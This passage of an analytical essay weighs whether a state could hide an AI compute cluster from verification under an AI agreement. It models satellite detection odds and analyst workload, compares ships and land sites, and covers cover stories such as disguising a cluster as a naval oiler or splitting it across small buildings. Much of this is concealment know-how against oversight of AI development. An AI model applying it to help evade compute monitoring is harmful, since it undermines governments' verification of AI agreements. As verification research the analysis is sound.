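Part of the increase comes from making the searchers worse on average, since they now have no chance of identifying some ships. But the figure would rise even if their average performance stayed the same. If *q* were 0.071 for the ships they didn't accept as ordinary, the average over all ships would still be 0.05, and the six-month figure would be 40 percent. Repeated looks mostly identify the easy ships, and the difficult ones remain, so using an average *q* makes a long search look more effective than it is.

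Repeated passes can help the searcher more than the formula allows, because ten images over two months show that a large ship at anchor never leaves, which a single image can't show. If this raised *q* from 0.05 to 0.2 after the tenth pass, the chance of escaping for six months would drop from 25 percent to about 1 percent. Somebody would have to keep the old detections and connect them. It also wouldn't help against a ship that analysts had already accepted as ordinary, so with the same 30 percent chance of acceptance, the chance of escaping would be 31 percent.

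### How many ships would analysts have to check?

The value of *q* depends partly on how many suspicious detections analysts have time to examine. Published radar data allow a rough estimate of the workload.

Global Fishing Watch and emLab's *Quantifying Ocean-based Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) draws on more than 32 million vessel detections in Sentinel-1 images since 2016, or about 280,000 a month. According to Paolo and colleagues, a little over half of detected vessels, or about 154,000 a month, are not fishing vessels. About 15.4 percent of those, or roughly 24,000 a month, have no matching broadcast.

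Most of these are too small to be compute ships. emLab divides the unmatched non-fishing detections into ten equal groups by length, so the longest group contains about 2,400 a month. Large ships usually broadcast. Only 6.2 percent of all detections in the longest group's length range lack a match, compared with 87.6 percent in the shortest range. The match rates also imply that the longest range includes a little over a quarter of all non-fishing vessels. A 150 MW ship with fuel for 90 days would probably be in that range, because it needs a hull at least as big as a medium-sized tanker's.

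A 10 MW ship could be much shorter. To be reasonably sure of including it, analysts might have to examine the three longest classes, or about 7,200 detections a month. Going by size alone, searching for the smaller ship would take about three times as much work.

These are counts of detections, and the same silent ship may appear several times a month. At five passes a month, 2,400 detections correspond to about 500 ships present at any one time, though that estimate could easily be off by half. One of the two radar satellites failed in December 2021, so the long-term average is lower than a full pair would produce. At the rate Paolo and colleagues recorded from 2017 to 2021, the longest class would have about 3,300 unmatched detections a month. Some of the unmatched ships were probably broadcasting where satellites receive AIS badly.

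No published figure shows what share of such detections analysts check today. The closest figures are in Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency*, which reports a total of 45 million vessel detections and more than 400 actions against vessels that the organization helped bring about in 2025, or about one action per 110,000 detections. Most of the detected vessels had done nothing wrong, so this ratio doesn't measure how many detections analysts checked, but it does show that a detection rarely leads to action.

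A government worried about compute ships could do far better. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each check, looking for archived photographs, examining nearby AIS tracks and comparing earlier detections. If each analyst completes 130 checks a month, 19 analysts could check all 2,400, and about 55 could check all 7,200.

Photographs would cost more than the analysts. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At $15, one 170-square-kilometre image costs $2,550, and an image for each of the 2,400 detections would cost about $6 million a month. At $300, the monthly total would be about $122 million. An agency would save most of this by photographing only the ships it couldn't account for using the archives.

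Suppose each check of a compute ship has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. If analysts check a quarter of the detections, *q* is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the value in the basic model. If they check all of them, *q* is 0.2 and the chance of escaping for six months falls from 25 percent to 0.3 percent. The one-in-five figure is another guess, and the independence problem remains. But checking every detection would take so few analysts that a staff shortage would be a poor reason for missing a large silent ship near the coast.

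The workload figures leave out some of the best hiding places, though. They mainly cover coastal seas, and emLab removes stationary objects and everything at known anchorages. The unmatched list also excludes ships that broadcast.

### Four ways to hide

The next table applies the model to four kinds of compute ship. It assumes that governments are searching for such ships and that *p* is 0.9. "Accepted" is the chance that searchers take the ship for something ordinary on every pass. The values of *q* and "accepted" are judgements based on how visible each ship's traces would be, so the differences between rows mean more than the exact percentages.

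| Ship | Power | Passes a month | q | Accepted | Still hidden after 3 months | Still hidden after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, on the high seas | 10 MW | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 78% | 61% |
| | 150 MW | 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 60% | 37% |
| Silent barge, moored in its own state's waters | 10 MW | 5 | 0.01 | 40% | 92% | 86% |
| | 150 MW | 5 | 0.05 | 30% | 65% | 48% |
| Broadcasting, declared as something else | 10 MW | 5 | 0.002 | 60% | 99% | 98% |
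| | 150 MW | 5 | 0.01 | 30% | 91% | 83% |
| Naval or government ship | 10 MW | 5 | 0.002 | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| | 150 MW | 5 | 0.01 | 60% | 95% | 90% |

**A silent ship on the high seas**, of either size, would most likely stay unidentified by never being seen. The number of satellite passes matters most, and the table assumes one a month, which is probably more than a searcher would get. Covering the whole ocean that often would take about 23 times as many radar images as Kroodsma and colleagues proposed for monitoring tuna fishing. If a satellite imaged the ship's patch of ocean only once in six months, the chance of going unseen for that long would rise to 92 percent for the smaller ship and 84 percent for the larger.

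Satellites that detect lights or radio signals could provide more chances to spot the ship, unless the crew kept its lights off and sent no radio signals. The voyage out adds a small risk. Crossing 200 nautical miles of coastal water at 12 knots takes about 17 hours. With an image every six days, there is about a 12 percent chance that one captures the ship during the crossing, and a crew that knew the satellite schedule could reduce that chance.

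Once a satellite imaged the ship, it would be harder to mistake for other traffic than in a busy port. Kroodsma and colleagues found that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35 percent of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar and 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. A ship without AIS is therefore not unusual in such waters, but one several times the length of a fishing vessel would be, so *q* is higher for this ship than for the others. It is lower at 10 MW because a smaller hull is easier to confuse with a large fishing vessel or a refrigerated cargo ship.

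A silent barge in its own state's waters can't easily avoid being imaged. It may have no AIS or IMO number, so the likely failure is that satellites image it but analysts can't identify it. They may mistake it for a work barge or floating power plant.

For this ship, *p* matters most, because filters that remove stationary objects can reduce it from 0.9 to almost zero. The table assumes that searchers keep the repeated detections, in which case the main uncertainty would be whether they accept the barge as ordinary.

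Unlike a ship at sea, the barge can also get its electricity through a cable from land, and would then have no hot generator exhausts. At 10 MW, a quay that supplies power to cruise ships might be enough. At 150 MW, the barge would need a large substation nearby, which analysts might notice at a quay with little industry.

A ship that broadcasts openly reveals its name from the start, so it can stay unidentified only if searchers mistake its purpose. More satellite passes would make little difference. The estimate depends mostly on the chance that searchers accept the cover story. They can reduce that chance by checking whether the ship's heat, movements and supplies fit its supposed job.

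Such a check is much more likely to expose the 150 MW ship, because few cover stories would explain its exhaust heat. Its operator would do better to declare it a power ship, but an analyst could then ask where the electricity was going.

**A naval or government ship** has the best chance in the model. Nobody expects it to broadcast, and other states can't lawfully board it. Foreign navies probably know the name of any large naval auxiliary, so if they fail to identify the compute ship, the likely reason is again that they mistake its purpose. The chance of acceptance matters most here too. A large fleet oiler would be a good disguise for the 150 MW cluster, because it has a reason to carry tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. Staying in one place for six months with all its generators running would look stranger, although naval auxiliaries do sometimes spend months in port.

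The table covers only what satellites would reveal. Insiders could change the results more than any sensor, especially for the last two ships. With the 250 insiders assumed earlier, the chance that nobody reports the project within six months is 88 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, and 28 percent if each has a 1 percent chance. Multiplying by these figures lowers the 150 MW naval ship's chance of staying unidentified for six months from 90 percent to 80 or 26 percent.

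### Finding a cluster on land

A state that wanted to hide a cluster could also put it in a building. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a cluster can get before searchers stop finding it. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, monitoring all new chips, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the third task to fail first as clusters get smaller.

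Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use at least 10 MW, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, provided that nobody is trying to hide them.

Cooling equipment makes larger data centres easier to identify. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre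 container, with nothing on the outside to identify it as a data centre.

The test is too small to establish that the limit is 10 MW. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method might start working anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Recognising real data centres also doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms. If a classifier examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads. That is about as many as there are data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which one estimate puts at 335 to 1,325.

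Deliberate hiding makes the results much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Roughly one million chips are missing from the records, but that number is only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the world's AI chips.

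Other research on land sites has mostly studied owners who weren't hiding. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish data centres in satellite images. When a search of the images fails, Epoch AI looks for documents such as building permits, which often give a more precise address. A secret site might have no such documents, or false ones. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even some ordinary data centres below 100 MW may be too obscure to find.

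The Federation of American Scientists is more optimistic about large sites. Its study of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found that satellite images could reveal differences between what companies announced and what they had built. But the study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the Federation warns that smaller ones in existing buildings may have no clear visual signs. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that visible-light images can always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly.

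Electricity records could help if the host country shared them. A 10 MW cluster draws steady power day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for a smelter, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, and the largest use up to 500 MW. An operator could also avoid the electricity company by generating power on site.

### The case for a ship

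A ship cooled by seawater doesn't need the cooling towers or rows of chillers that make a 10 MW data centre conspicuous on land. It also doesn't need a grid connection, and a state can install the cluster in an existing hull.

A compute ship can also move, unlike a suspicious building, which satellites can keep photographing for years. The crew could sail to another ocean during the notice period before an inspection, or finish a 90-day run before analysts had worked through the evidence. A country's leaders might reasonably prefer a ship if the agreement gave inspectors wide access to the country's industrial sites but not to its navy.

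Inspections on land could become fairly thorough. Baker and colleagues suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, examining records from suppliers of specialised equipment, and combining satellite or infrared images with visits to suspicious sites. A small country with few large buildings would find it hard to hide a 150 MW site from such a search on land, but a ship would let it put the site anywhere in the ocean.

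### The case against a ship

There are far fewer large ships than buildings, so a few dozen analysts could examine every large, silent ship in the monitored coastal waters, but nobody could visit every factory, warehouse and mine that might hold a 10 MW cluster.

A ship is also easier to approach than a cluster hidden in a building on land. On the high seas, a foreign navy can follow a ship at close range, photograph its funnels and measure its heat without permission, but it can't lawfully fly a drone over a factory in another country.

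Teague and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring land to the seabed, and most of these also favor land over ships. Equipment can arrive at an ordinary industrial building in normal deliveries, and nobody would notice the staff coming and going. A mine or artificial cavern can have its own power supply, and its construction can pass for mining or civil engineering. Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from the underground machinery, but someone would have to place them nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations.

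Land also makes it easier to divide a cluster. A state could spread 150 MW across about 50 buildings of 3 MW each, a size that the classifier missed, and connect them with fibre-optic cables. Training one model would be less efficient than in a single building, but much easier than on ships that share data by satellite. But 50 sites would need more staff, so more people could report them.

At 10 MW, a building is the better choice for almost any state. It is cheaper and easier to repair than a ship, and the state can hide the cooling equipment that would otherwise reveal the cluster. At 150 MW the choice is closer, because the power supply and waste heat are hard to hide anywhere. A large country with mines, heavy industry and control over its own airspace would probably still choose a building on land. A ship makes most sense for a state that expects intrusive inspections at home and has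 a navy whose ships the agreement doesn't cover.
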